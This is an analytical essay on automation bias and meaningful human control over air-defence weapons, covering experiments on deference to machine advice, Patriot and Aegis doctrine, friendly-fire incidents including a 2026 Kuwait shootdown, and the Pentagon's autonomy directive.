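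The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. I doubt that figure. According to the paper, the analysis counted only AI advice that contradicted the person's first answer, which should be about half of the AI advice in the easier rounds. But about 44% of the cadets' 2,360 trials had AI advice, and half of those were in the easier rounds. That is about 519 trials, and the analysis uses 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed was counted as having rejected correct advice.

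#### Random advice about killing

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2024). Participants saw a series of eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

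| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The online group did worse than chance. Participants didn't know that the advice was random, but the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their answers 68% of the time for a humanlike robot and 65% of the time for a plain machine that communicated by text.

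Whether this was irrational depends on what participants could know. They had no feedback on their accuracy and were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those tested online rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who believes the robot is more capable should usually switch to its answer. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent without evidence. A crew could make the same mistake with a newly installed aid, but the crew would normally have some record of the aid's performance. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

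People don't defer to machines on everything. In a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. This is compatible with the other results, since a person can distrust a computer's moral judgment and still trust its radar data. People's written accounts of their reasons are also weaker evidence of deference than whether they change their answers.

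#### How well volunteers represent crews

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for military operators, because fairly junior personnel would identify the aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The West Point results weaken this argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But cadets aren't air-defence crews either, and these cadets took a 12-minute survey alone for a small amount of course credit.

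Real crews know their equipment and can consult colleagues, which should help them catch errors. But they may also have seen the same computer be right for months, and no experiment with 10 or 12 trials can build that much trust. The rate of automation bias in crews could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies. The studies are more useful for showing what makes people rely on advice than for predicting how often a crew will fire because of a wrong label.

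### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis do similar jobs and offer their crews similar modes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Aegis gives crews finer control over identification than Patriot does, with separate rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing apparent clutter from the display. Removing apparent clutter can lead to errors of omission, because operators cannot question a track they no longer see.

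The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot crews, and critics said the crews' training emphasised rote drills over judgement. According to the CSET study, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

The Navy tended to rely on the crew to identify tracks. Several qualified sailors take part, and they can identify a track by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. But it also wrote in the same passage that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could learn from this to doubt the equipment in general and still treat a missing reply as proof that a contact was hostile.

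The official inquiry into the Vincennes incident found that the ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing but had not established that it was civilian. This supports a narrower claim than the CSET study makes. The study presents the Vincennes as the opposite of the Patriot accidents because people disregarded a computer that had correctly identified an airliner. The captain's adviser also left the altitude readout unchecked, which suggests neglect more than distrust of the computer.

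The study was published in November 2024 and covers no naval error after 1988. The shootdown by the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg happened a month later, despite a tradition of human judgement. Navy investigators blamed it partly on the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology.

Two weapons and a few accidents can't show how much difference doctrine makes. Thousands of friendly flights passed over the Patriots in 2003, and a fair comparison would also have to count the bad recommendations that each service's crews refused. The Army's guidance and training are still a plausible cause of its crews' excessive trust, and the Army could change them without new hardware.

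### Remedies and the seconds they cost

In the earlier example, one operator judging five drones at 20 seconds each finished four by second 80, five seconds before the deadline. Any remedy that adds more than 1.25 seconds to each judgement will therefore cost the operator the fourth decision as well as the fifth. With some invented delays:

| Remedy | Time per drone | Decisions by second 85 |
|---|---|---|
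| None | 20 s | 4 |
| Enter an identity before seeing the computer's | 22 s | 3 |
| Read the computer's reasons | 24 s | 3 |
| Wait 10 seconds before approving | 30 s | 2 |

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators who commit to a decision before they see the computer's answer can't simply copy it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews the evidence and concludes that techniques like this reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such techniques failed, especially with people who dislike effortful thinking.

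Holbrook's participants always answered before hearing from the robot, and most still changed their answers when the robot's answer differed. No group heard the robot's advice first, so participants might have done even worse without answering first. But answering first seems to offer little protection to people who are unsure of their answers, as operators often are about difficult tracks.

#### Reasons and uncertainty

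Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation such as "Hostile: no IFF reply, outside approved routes" meets that condition if the operator can confirm both points at a glance, but a paragraph about how the software classifies radar signals does not.

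A statement of uncertainty helps only if it is accurate and people act on it. The cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, but the young civilians didn't, so crews probably need training in what a figure such as "70% likely hostile" means. If the computer is right only half the time when it displays 70%, the figure will mislead even careful operators.

#### Planted errors

Supervisors could insert false labels to keep operators alert. If the computer mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator sees 40 tracks in a watch, the operator will see a real error about once in 25 watches. One planted error per watch would make checking worthwhile again. Indirect evidence suggests this could help. People who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, and people make fewer automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy varies.

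Planted errors take no time during an attack if supervisors use them only in quiet periods, but they are dangerous on a live weapon. An operator who misses the error could fire at a friendly aircraft, and one who expects tests could dismiss a real attack as another test. Simulators avoid both problems, although crews know the attack is simulated. On a live console, the system should block any launch at a mislabelled track and end the test as soon as a real threat appears.

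#### Forced delays

A pause before approval gives operators time to think but doesn't ensure that they examine anything new. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, reviews earlier experiments in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance. The most effective interventions were often those people found most frustrating, and too much disruption can add to mental load and worsen performance. Asking the operator a specific question, such as "Is any patrol due back?", is likely to make better use of a five-second pause than only locking the approval button.

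#### A second person

If two people each miss 30% of wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of wrong labels will get past both of them. But if they look at the same screen and the first announces "hostile", the second may miss nearly all the wrong labels the first missed. The second person should therefore judge separately or use a different source, such as a call to the patrol's controller.

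A second operator can either check the first one's work or take half the tracks. If both judge all five drones, they finish four by the deadline. If they divide the drones between them, they finish all five by second 60 and could use the remaining 25 seconds to check the most doubtful one separately.

#### Consent in place of a veto

Requiring consent protects friendly aircraft from an operator's inattention, but not from an operator who approves whatever the computer recommends.

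Routine approval can become meaningless. In a March 2026 article in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with obscure error messages, and operators had to press P to proceed. They did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually without harm, so the key press became a habit. The machine's software had serious faults, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

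Commanders can measure the value of an approval by how much more often operators approve right recommendations than wrong ones. Suppose the computer is right 95% of the time. If operators approve 99% of its right recommendations and 98% of its wrong ones, an approved recommendation has a 95.05% chance of being right, barely higher than before approval. If they instead approve only 20% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to about 98.9%. Commanders could estimate these rates in a simulator with planted errors. They can't estimate them from a log of live approvals, because either an excellent computer or an inattentive crew could produce a 99% approval rate.

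Dickerson calls it a design failure when an operator's only job is to approve a machine's actions, and thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. The first point is persuasive, but the second goes too far for air defence, because even a careless operator may notice something wrong, and a system that needs consent will hold fire if nobody answers. Kahn also regards the person in the loop as a false comfort, but she has more confidence in testing, doctrine and training, which take no time during an attack.

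Designers can also require fewer but more informative actions, such as answering a question about the evidence instead of clicking. They can reserve the slower checks for tracks with conflicting evidence. In the example, the operator could spend five extra seconds on one doubtful drone and still finish the fourth decision exactly at second 85.

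## What makes human control meaningful

An operator who approves almost every recommendation, right or wrong, is in the loop but has little influence on what the weapon hits. *Meaningful human control* is the standard that a person must control the use of force in substance and not only in form. Several competing versions of the standard differ on who must exercise this control, when, and over how much.

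### The main accounts

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate with a series of papers, beginning in 2013, which argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain why many governments found this easier to discuss than a ban. The idea requires no technical knowledge, and it replaces an argument that was hard to settle, about where automation ends and autonomy begins, with a question about what people have to control. Its vagueness also helped, because states that disagreed could all support it. But that vagueness also lets a government endorse the phrase without committing itself to any particular practice.

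Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more exact standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). It requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must also test the weapon, and operators must train on it, well enough for people to control it effectively. An operator who fires at a drone without knowing that the IFF equipment is broken may not know enough to meet this standard, however carefully he thinks about the shot. The standard does not specify how long before the shot the decision may come, so an officer who switches a gun to automatic for ten minutes may also be making an informed decision.

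The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Tracking, which here is unrelated to radar, means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

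If a friendly helicopter takes off from an airbase, that is a reason not to fire at slow, low tracks nearby. A system meets the tracking condition in this respect if it then stops firing at them, even if nobody presses a button. It fails if it keeps recommending the helicopter as a target, and an operator who approves every recommendation does nothing to correct this. The difficulty is deciding which reasons are relevant. Software could respond perfectly to a commander who cares only about the runway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude that case by requiring moral reasons, but designers still have to decide which moral reasons the software should respond to, and how strongly.

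Amoroso and Tamburrini start from what the person is there to do. They give human controllers three roles:

- A *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm to them.
- An *accountability attractor* is someone whom a court can justly hold responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a person, and not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

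They doubt that one level of control can secure all three roles for every weapon. They therefore propose a strict default and let states agree on exceptions, which depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works:

| Use of the weapon | Minimum human role |
|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | Choose the target, alone or from a program's suggestions |
| Planned attack on a target that people chose in advance | Approve the attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
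| Attack on people, or on vehicles with people inside, where there are no civilians | Approve each target that the program selects |
| Purely defensive fire at objects with nobody inside | Supervise, with the power to veto |

Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as learned decision-making, swarming or searching an area for hours, push the required level back up.

Applied literally, these rules are stricter than existing air-defence practice. A Patriot in automatic mode could fire at ballistic missiles under the last exception if the airspace was orderly enough. A Patriot used in semi-automatic mode against crewed aircraft near a civil air route would fit none of the exceptions, because the computer selects the target and the operator only approves it. States could negotiate another exception for this case. Otherwise the operator would have to choose from several possible targets,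 which takes longer and might not improve the choice.

### An operator who approves everything and a commander who cannot intervene

Two invented cases show where the accounts differ. In the first, an operator receives 40 recommendations in one night and approves each within two seconds, without reading the evidence. In the second, a ship's commander permits a gun to fire for the next ten minutes, but only at objects within five kilometres of the ship that are approaching faster than 250 metres per second. The control link then fails, and she cannot stop the gun.

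| Account | The operator | The commander |
|---|---|---|
| Informed decision | Fails, because he knows nothing about the targets | Passes if she knew enough about the likely targets, the gun and the area |
| Tracking and tracing | Depends on how the rest of the system behaves and who else can answer for it | Passes if the gun still responds to the facts that matter |
| Three human roles | Fails, although he formally approves every target | Usually fails, unless her limits are extremely tight |

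Under the tracking and tracing criteria, a weapon may be under meaningful human control even if the operator contributes nothing, provided that the software reliably avoids firing on friendly aircraft and a commander understands it well enough to answer for its mistakes. This position is coherent, but the control then comes from the designers and the commander, so an army that cites the operator as its safeguard is misdescribing its system.

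A commander's control over an engagement depends on how much can change after she gives the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of "robust tracking control". Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. They reply that she can rely on this only if the real situation resembles the one she had in mind, and that she should be less confident in crowded or fast-changing places.

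The longer an automated weapon operates, the more likely an unscheduled friendly aircraft is to enter its area. Suppose this happens at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one aircraft arrives during the commander's ten minutes is 1 − e^(−1/60), or less than 2%. Israel's Harpy NG drone can search an assigned area for up to nine hours, and over that full period the chance is 59%. In the commander's case, limits on speed and height reduce the risk further, but only if the gun measures both correctly.

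Amoroso and Tamburrini call control through such limits "boxed autonomy" and reject it unless the box is so small in space and time that a person still chooses the targets. For instance, an officer may fire a salvo of homing missiles at one line of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The commander's ten minutes over empty sea might also qualify, although nobody can say exactly how small the box must be.

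### The argument against automatic modes

Opponents of automatic fire can put their case in four steps:

1. Lethal force requires judgement in context by a responsible person.
2. That judgement must concern each attack.
3. It requires understanding, time and the power to refuse.
4. When a system is saturated with targets, its supervisors lack these.

If all four are true, automatic fire under saturation is unacceptable wherever it may kill people, because the weapon will attack without the judgement that lethal force requires.

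#### Judgement by a responsible person

The laws of war support the demand for judgement in context because they require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A drone's track does not show whether its wreckage would fall on a hospital, or whether the fuel depot it threatens is worth that risk. Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders have a legal duty to make this assessment themselves, although courts compare it with what a reasonable commander would have decided.

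Machines also make unfamiliar mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that even a machine with a better average record than soldiers could make a disastrous mistake that a person would easily have caught. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person can see something the machine cannot, because an operator who is given only the machine's label cannot tell when it is wrong.

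A separate argument appeals to dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that killing must acknowledge the victim as a person, and that this acknowledgment is missing if nobody decides whether the victim lives or dies. Susanne Burri replies that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a lawful target is still a human being, so the moral decision involves more than checking that the target is lawful.

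Burri's comparison leaves out the people who chose to release the machine. Even so, the dignity argument does little to distinguish one air-defence mode from another. An operator who approves a shot at a symbol on a screen has no more relationship with the pilot than an officer who switched on automatic mode an hour earlier. The people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 died because humans decided to fire, but it is hard to see how that decision acknowledged them as persons when the ship's crew believed they were firing at a fighter.

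#### Judgement about each attack

An "attack" can mean one missile, a salvo or a whole operation, and requiring human judgement about each attack is plausible only on some of these readings. Requiring a separate decision for every missile would rule out firing a salvo at a line of tanks, while treating a whole operation as one attack would let a commander approve a month of attacks in a single decision. The middle reading is the most defensible because it lets one judgement cover several targets only if the person knows which they are and has the same grounds for attacking each. An operator can then approve attacks on five drones together after checking all five, but cannot in the same sense approve attacks on "whatever comes from the north tonight".

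#### Understanding, time and power to refuse

Bode and Watts give three conditions for meaningful control over a particular targeting decision. Operators need a working understanding of how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine instead of trusting it too much. They must also be able to abort the attack. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are similar. The person must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act on the decision.

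Enough time for the checks that could change the decision is a better standard than time to deliberate. If height, speed and an IFF reply would distinguish a missile from an airliner, the operator needs time to check all three. More time doesn't help if no available check could change the decision. Devitt quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who would give decision-makers "sufficient time to be deliberative", and argues that training can speed up reflexes but not reflection. Yet a pilot who fires back at an attacker within two seconds may act responsibly, because training and clear evidence have already settled the relevant questions.

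An operator's power to refuse depends partly on their orders and on how refusing could affect their career. An operator with a working stop button may not feel free to use it if superiors punish every missed attacker but never ask about hasty approvals. Devitt adds that people who cannot keep up with fast machines may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, because they fear blame.

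#### Saturation

Saturation removes these conditions in many attacks but not all, depending on the crew, the console and the number of targets. One operator who needs 20 seconds per drone cannot judge five drones by second 85, but two operators can. With 50 drones, even two operators would need to group the drones or follow rules agreed in advance.

The best-known accidents only weakly support the idea that meaningful control depends on how much time operators have per target. The crews that shot down the Tornado and Iran Air Flight 655 were each judging a single aircraft, and lack of understanding was a bigger problem for them than lack of time. Having few aircraft to judge therefore does not guarantee meaningful control.

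An operator in semi-automatic mode who approves ten shots in ten seconds supplies no more judgement than a supervisor who watches ten automatic launches. Semi-automatic mode still has one advantage, which is that the system does not fire on tracks the operator hasn't reached. The argument also implies that nobody should fire without judgement in either mode, and that a crew which runs out of time should let the remaining targets pass, which differs from what its supporters usually want. Whether letting targets pass is acceptable depends on what they are and what they will destroy.

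### Can a person exercise control in advance?

The four steps concern judgement at the console, which several writers think is the wrong place to look for it. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes military targeting as a long process in which many people find, check and approve targets before anyone launches a weapon. A pilot who releases a bomb on a planned target may rely almost entirely on these people's work. If the attack is under human control, that control cannot consist only of what the pilot knows at the moment of release.

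This is a strong reply, because a planning staff with two days, a lawyer and several sources can judge a fixed target far better than an operator with 20 seconds. The Dutch government made a similar argument with its "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control at this stage may suit known targets, but object that it helps little with targets that appear during the operation. Relying on planning would also leave the weapon unrestrained after launch, when the state still has a duty to protect civilians.

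Their objection applies well to air defence, because planners seldom know which aircraft will arrive. They know the defended sites, the approved routes and the kinds of threat. They can decide in advance what evidence should permit a shot, but they cannot know then whether that evidence will identify the right object.

Devitt offers the most developed proposal for bridging that gap. She compares a commander of fast autonomous weapons with a patient who writes an *advance care directive*, which sets out what doctors should do if the patient can no longer decide. The commander would write an *advance control directive* that authorises certain actions under certain conditions and specifies what the system must not do. Before signing, the commander would work through slowed-down simulations of fast engagements, consult experts and learn how the system reaches its decisions. After an incident,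 investigators could compare what happened with what the commander authorised.

The airbase commander might begin with 100 recorded raids. She would watch the system handle each one at a tenth of normal speed, mark the shots she would have refused, and change the conditions until such shots became rare. This gives her time to think that no operator would have during a raid. It also makes it harder for her to say afterwards that she did not understand the system she had switched on.

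Devitt acknowledges that medicine's experience with advance care directives is a warning. The directives have been useful for some patients, such as people with dementia, but a large body of evidence has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. War is at least as unpredictable, but Devitt responds that a weapon, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that commanders can limit it to a small set of functions they can plan for.

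The comparison is weaker on consent, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander accepts them mostly on behalf of other people. Devitt responds that commanders also face legal responsibility and *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having caused or allowed a wrong. Commanders therefore have a reason to take the process seriously, but the pilot of an off-course aircraft still has no say in it.

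Advance control works best when the conditions are few, measurable and likely to stay true until the weapon fires. A directive to shoot down ballistic missiles in a closed airspace for ten minutes nearly meets these criteria. A directive that covers "hostile aircraft" for a week does not, because the hardest judgement, deciding which aircraft are hostile, still has to be made later.

### Missiles, people and the lives of defenders

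In the four-step argument, lethal force means force against people, but most automatic defences fire at objects with nobody inside. The strongest version of this reply is that the argument does not apply to these defences at all, because destroying a missile kills nobody except through falling debris. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly agree. They allow supervision with a veto for purely defensive weapons of this kind, and they note that no one has challenged the automatic functions of Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis gun system in international forums.

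Intending to fire only at missiles protects people only to the extent that the system can distinguish missiles from aircraft. The Patriot that destroyed an F-18 in 2003 was defending against missiles, so it would have met a rule about the weapon's purpose, but it would probably have failed a rule about where the weapon operates, because thousands of friendly flights were crossing the area. The exception for missiles therefore also needs a condition about air traffic that must be met at the time of firing.

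Holding fire can also kill people. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship within a minute, an operator can judge three of them in time, and each interceptor stops its target with probability 0.8. If every shot needs individual approval, the ship stops 2.4 missiles on average and takes 7.6 hits. With automatic fire, it stops eight on average and takes two hits. Someone who insists on individual approval accepts 5.6 more hits, and the sailors below deck have no more say in that decision than the pilot of a misidentified aircraft has in the decision to fire.

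This is the best argument for automatic mode, and appealing to human dignity does not answer it, because the sailors have dignity too. But it justifies automatic fire only against attacks as fast and as clearly hostile as this one. It is weaker if the operator can approve the ten missiles as a group, or if an earlier warning allows a second operator to help. It also assumes that the targets are real. The danger to the sailors during the worst minute of the day does not by itself justify leaving automatic mode on all day in airspace full of friendly jets.

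### The Kuwait shootdown and human error

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is a striking case of human error without an automatic weapon. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

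The statement did not specify a weapon. A March 2026 article in The War Zone cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The Journal's three sources were familiar only with initial reports. A video that surfaced later appears to show the fighter close enough for its pilot to see the target. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, treats the video as probably genuine but unconfirmed. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not, and wondered whether ground controllers had led the Kuwaiti pilot to see what he expected.

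A pilot should normally query the aircraft's IFF transponder first and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by eye. Another former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the lack of a reply would not by itself have justified firing, because the aircraft also had to show hostile intent. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

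As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published final findings. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a tally updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire without naming the shooter. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports another explanation from three men on Iranian state television, who said they had flown two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack a US Army camp and that their intrusion caused the confusion. They have an interest in claiming this, although a real intrusion would help explain why a pilot expected enemy fighters.

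If the press accounts are right, a person in a cockpit chose the targets and fired three times, possibly with the aircraft in view. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots also misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and killed 26 people. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that an American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what US Central Command's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command did not say whether the other aircraft had a crew.

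These cases show that a human decision does not always keep friendly aircraft safe, but not that a machine would do better. Nobody knows how an automatic system would have classified the F-15Es, or what part computers and controllers played in the Kuwaiti pilot's mistake. A fair comparison needs error rates for people and machines in the same conditions, counting correct decisions not to fire as well as mistakes.

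Even a machine with fewer errors may work better with a person than alone, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 friendly and 100 hostile aircraft pass a battery. The machine alone would fire at 2% of the friends and miss 5% of the enemies, while a person alone would do worse on both:

| Who decides | Friends fired at | Enemies let through |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 20 | 5 |
| Person alone (5% and 10% errors) | 50 | 10 |
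| Both must agree, with independent errors | 1 | 14.5 |

Adding the less accurate person to the machine spares 19 friends but misses 9.5 more attackers. That is a good trade unless missing an attacker is at least twice as bad as downing a friend. The benefit depends on the person judging independently, because if they copy the machine's label, the results stay close to those of the machine alone.

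People also want more from human control than accuracy. The Kuwaiti pilot may have had as much control as any account requires and still made a terrible mistake, but investigators can at least ask him what he saw, what his controllers told him and why he fired again.

### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts think that human control in air defence has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators often cannot deliberate during an engagement, because the system is too fast and its tasks are too complex. Second, computers have taken over one task after another over several decades, so the phrase "human control" now refers to less. People who once controlled the weapon now supervise it, in roles Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex".

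They argue more broadly that this practice has created a norm, an unspoken understanding of what counts as appropriate. As more states bought and operated such systems, the reduced human role came to seem normal, without any government having to announce that a brief chance to veto was enough. If diplomats assume that existing air defences are acceptable, a future rule on meaningful control could adopt the low standard that these systems set.

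The evidence comes from a catalogue of automated features in 28 systems and a closer study of failures that brought down civilian and military aircraft. It shows convincingly that automation is widespread and that operators in the failures had poor means of checking it. The evidence that the norm for acceptable human control has changed is weaker, because Bode and Watts selected the detailed cases for their disastrous outcomes, and a catalogue of features cannot show what officials thought acceptable in 1980 and in 2020. Missiles also became faster, so governments may have accepted less control reluctantly because they had no alternative.

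Practice has sometimes moved toward more human control. Britain's Brimstone missile originally searched for targets by itself within an area that a person had chosen. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let people select targets with a laser. Bode and Watts recognise that accidents have led to tactical changes in air defence, but argue that the accidents have not prompted anyone to reconsider whether adding more automation is wise. This more modest claim fits the record better than the claim that human control has steadily declined.

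They also conclude that the interaction between person and machine during an engagement matters more than control in earlier stages, such as design. Their cases support this for misidentified aircraft, because an alert operator with better information might have stopped those shots. But earlier decisions determine what information, training and time the operator has. For example, a designer who leaves out of the display how long ago a track was identified reduces the operator's control years before the engagement.

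Hawley claims that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. This is true if the crew approves whatever appears, whichever mode the system is in, but not quite true if the crew freezes, because a semi-automatic weapon then holds fire. A poorly trained crew can also be worse than no crew. In 2003, a Patriot director released a missile by ordering the launchers made ready. An inspector can therefore learn very little from the mode's label until someone has watched the crew refuse a bad recommendation.

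### Who answers for a bad shot

Discussions of responsibility usually begin with the gap that can arise when an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier had chosen it. The commander may have been unable to foresee the fault, the programmers may not have known where the weapon would operate, and the testers could not have tried every situation. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject state compensation as a substitute because it would repair the loss but would not condemn the wrong the way criminal punishment does.

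In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest operator can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The organisation then has someone to blame and less reason to repair the system.

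A rule that only requires an accountable person could make this worse. An army could satisfy it by seating a private at the console and recording every approval under his name. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by asking for control that allows courts to assign responsibility *justly*. Their solution depends heavily on that word, which requires an operator who could have decided otherwise for good reasons.

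Devitt describes an otherwise sane and conscientious soldier who is not responsible for the result because his diminished role in a complex system has taken away his freedom, awareness and capacity to act. Whether this describes the operator who approved 40 recommendations in two seconds each depends on the circumstances. If he had a minute for each and ignored a clear warning, much of the blame is his. If he had two seconds and orders to trust the computer, the blame belongs mainly to whoever gave those orders and set the staffing. If he could have reported beforehand that the job was impossible and said nothing, he bears some of it too. Blaming a commander does not automatically clear an operator, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity.

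The commander who loses her link is responsible for what she could reasonably have foreseen, including an unscheduled aircraft in a busy corridor or a link that fails under jamming. If she knew of these risks and had no good reason to run them, being unable to intervene later is no excuse, because she chose to depend on a weapon she might not be able to stop. She is much less to blame for a freak fault in the gun if she had closed the airspace, kept the period of automatic operation short and had sound tests of the gun. The outcome may then be terrible without anyone having committed a crime, as sometimes happens with ordinary machinery.

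Hindsight makes a crew's decision harder to judge. After an accident, investigators know which symbol was the friendly jet and can easily find the clue that the crew overlooked. They could replay the engagement in a simulator for 20 other qualified crews, with the same displays, orders and time to decide, mixed with other scenarios so that nobody expects the mistake. If 18 of them also fire, the cause is probably the equipment, training or orders. If only two do, the original crew has more to explain. The replay cannot reproduce fear or fatigue after a long night, so even a crew that did worse than the others might deserve some allowance.

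## What the rules require of designers and operators

If most qualified crews would have fired at the same friendly jet, the fault probably lies in the equipment, training or orders, and investigators need a standard for judging those. For American weapons, the main standard is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It is internal policy for the armed services and Pentagon offices, so it applies to manufacturers mainly through their contracts.

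### Human judgment without approval of each shot

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way, because the same directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input.

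Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service gives a better reading, quoted in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). She writes that people must be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, but need not control it manually, so someone may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. A ship's commander who checks that the sea is empty before switching a gun to automatic could therefore comply.

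Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, headed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the directive was last revised. According to Breaking Defense (2023), he told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

The directive does not define "appropriate". One reason to leave it open is that engaging a missile over an empty sea and a truck in a town require different amounts of judgment. But a programme manager can then call almost any level of judgment appropriate, and critics have no figure to compare it with.

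The rule also covers only what a design allows. If an operator approves 40 recommendations in two seconds each, the weapon does not breach the rule as long as the console gave the operator enough time and information to review them more carefully. The operator has a separate duty to use the weapon with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

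### What a design team could be held to

The requirements for consoles are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the console readily, and it should make clear which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Under the Patriot arrangement of 2003, an order to make launchers ready also fired a missile, which would be hard to reconcile with the first of those duties. On the Gettysburg in 2024, the watchstanders did not know that their IFF was failing. Feedback on status ought to reveal that kind of fault.

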